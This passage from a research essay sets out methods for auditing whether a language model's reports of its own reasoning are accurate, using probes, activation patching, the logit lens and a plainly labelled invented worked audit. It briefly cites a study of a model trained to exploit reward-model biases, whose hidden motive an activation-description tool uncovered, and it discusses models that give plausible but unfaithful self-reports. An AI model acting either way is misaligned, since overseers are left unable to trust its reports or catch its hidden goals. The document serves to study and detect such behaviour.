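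In two other cases, the ratings moved the wrong way. Pushing a one-billion-parameter model towards "focused" lowered its focus rating, and the same happened with impulsivity in an eight-billion-parameter model. Martorell and Bianchi suspected poor probes and left these cases out when they calculated how accuracy changed with model size. The exclusion is reasonable if the probes were at fault, but a bad self-report would produce the same result. An audit of self-reports can't discard a case just because the report moved the wrong way, since doing so would remove the failures the audit is meant to find.

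### Controls for guessing and imitation

A report can pass several of these tests because the model has learned what such reports usually contain. Ryd's addition task showed that an auditor should ask the original model for the same timeline and count only the trained model's improvement over it. Another useful baseline is a model that sees the prompt and answer but no activations, like the text-only model in Li and colleagues' study of activation descriptions.

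To test for privileged access, the auditor can also train a different model on the same reports. In a related comparison without any extra training, Naphade and colleagues had models predict their own outputs, such as the third word of a reply, and had other models predict the same outputs. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021), but predicting an output isn't the same as describing the steps behind it.

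They also tested whether a model was just reporting its first reaction. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and recorded its choices after written reasoning. They then asked it, without reasoning, either to choose immediately or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer than the immediate choices to what it chose after reasoning. A timeline needs the same control, because a model could report that it settled early on whichever answer it now favours.

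The last control is a task unlike those in training. If a model was trained to write timelines on addition problems, the auditor can test it on a task with a hidden subtraction. A model that has learned only the usual form of a timeline will probably report an addition. Addition problems with new numbers wouldn't reveal this.

### A worked audit

The following audit is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and all the results are invented. It uses Ryd's Subtracted Table Lookup task, where α is 17, β is 5 and the colour table lists 12 as green. The model answers "green" in a single forward pass, so "before" and "after" refer to the order through the layers. It then gives a timeline of four lines, each of which the auditor turns into a test:

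| Line of the timeline | Test | Result if the line is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I found 17 for α and 5 for β. | Train probes to read each letter's number at the last token of the prompt. | The probes read 17 and 5, and do much worse on letters that the question didn't include. |
| 2. I subtracted 5 from 17 and got 12. | Replace the internal 12 with a 7 from another prompt. | The answer changes to the colour for 7. |
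| 3. I looked up 12 and found green. | Change the internal colour for the table's entry for 12 to yellow. | The answer changes to yellow, and changing other entries has no effect. |
| 4. I settled on green only after I had the 12. | Find the first layer where replacing the 12 changes the answer, and the first from which green stays the most likely colour. | The 12 comes first. |

The second test needs a donor prompt whose table differs from the original. For example, the donor might have 20 and 13, which differ by 7, and a table that lists 7 as blue, while the original table lists 7 as red. If the patched model answers "red", the patch transferred the difference, which the model then looked up in the original table. If it answers "blue", the patch transferred the donor's finished answer, and the auditor should try an earlier layer. The auditor must also replace only the part of the activation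 that a probe links to the difference, because patching the whole activation might also copy 20 and 13, which later layers could subtract again.

Forced answering doesn't help with the fourth test because there is no written reasoning to interrupt. The auditor can instead apply the logit lens at each layer, though an answer that is readable at one layer may still change in later layers.

Each failure has more than one possible meaning:

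- **The probes can't read 17 and 5.** The model may not have retrieved them, or it may hold them at another token or in a form that the probes miss.
- **The answer stays green when the 12 becomes a 7.** The model may not have used the difference, it may have a backup copy, or the patch may have missed the part it uses. If the same patch works on most other prompts, the first explanation becomes more likely for this one.
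- **Changing the entry for 12 has no effect.** The model may have read the colour at an earlier layer than the one the auditor changed.
- **Green is the most likely colour before the 12 has any effect.** The timeline may have the order wrong, or the lens may have picked up an early guess.

The auditor should score content and order separately. Content is the share of reported steps that the tests confirm. Order is the share of pairs of confirmed steps that the timeline puts in the right sequence. Suppose the tests show that the model found the numbers, then the difference, then the colour. Three possible timelines would score as follows:

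| Reported steps | Content | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 5, then 12, then green | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 17 and 5, then green, then 12 as a check | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| 17 and 5, then a sum of 22, then green | 2/3 | 1/1 |

A single score would hide the difference between the second and third timelines. The second has all the right steps but wrongly presents the calculation as a check on an answer the model already had. The third has a false step, but its two true steps are in the right order. If two steps happen in parallel, the auditor should leave that pair out of the order score unless the model claims in the timeline that one came first.

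To find out whether the model has reworked the problem from the tables, the auditor repeats the second test, removes the patch once the model has answered "red", and then asks for a timeline. A model that reworks the problem will report 12, while one that draws on what happened should report 7. But a model could also find 7 by working backwards from "red", so the auditor also lists 3 as red in the table. Working backwards would then produce 7 only about half the time, and a much higher rate would suggest that the report depends on the altered state.

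The model's natural mistakes are useful for the same reason. If it answers wrongly because it computed 13 instead of 12, an accurate timeline will include the 13, while a second model that has only learned the rule will report 12.

### Missing steps and conflicting evidence

The audit can confirm the four lines, but it can't prove that nothing is missing. The position of green in the table might also have influenced the model, and none of the four tests would detect this. The auditor can test for that influence only after thinking of it, so influences that nobody has thought of go untested.

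A tool that describes activations doesn't solve the problem. Each NLA reads only one layer, and an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. What an NLA finds can also depend on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of the reward models that score AI systems. An NLA just before the middle of the network revealed this motive, while NLAs two thirds of the way through revealed some of the biases but not the motive. Reading every token also takes too much compute to be practical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

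A check cannot always settle a conflict between a report and an imperfect tool. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, the model's happiness ratings rose slightly over time while the probe's readings stayed flat. The probe may have missed part of the state, or the ratings may have risen for an unrelated reason. Martorell and Bianchi would decide case by case which source to trust. A third method can help only if it doesn't share a weakness with either of the other two.

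As reports become more accurate, a larger share of the tool's rejections will be mistakes, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the tool rejects 80% of false lines and 10% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 lines are false, it will reject 400 false lines and 50 true ones, so about 11% of its rejections will be mistakes. If training reduces the number of false lines to 50, it will reject 40 false lines and 95 true ones, so about 70% of its rejections will be mistakes.

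To estimate these error rates, researchers need cases where they already know the truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) creates such cases by filling the slots of a fixed story or marketplace scene, so that the correct content of every activation is known without a judge. Planted states serve the same purpose. But the error rates may differ for a model's natural reasoning, where the auditor doesn't know the truth in advance. If a report on natural reasoning includes a subtraction and the patch has no effect, "unresolved" may be the most accurate audit entry.
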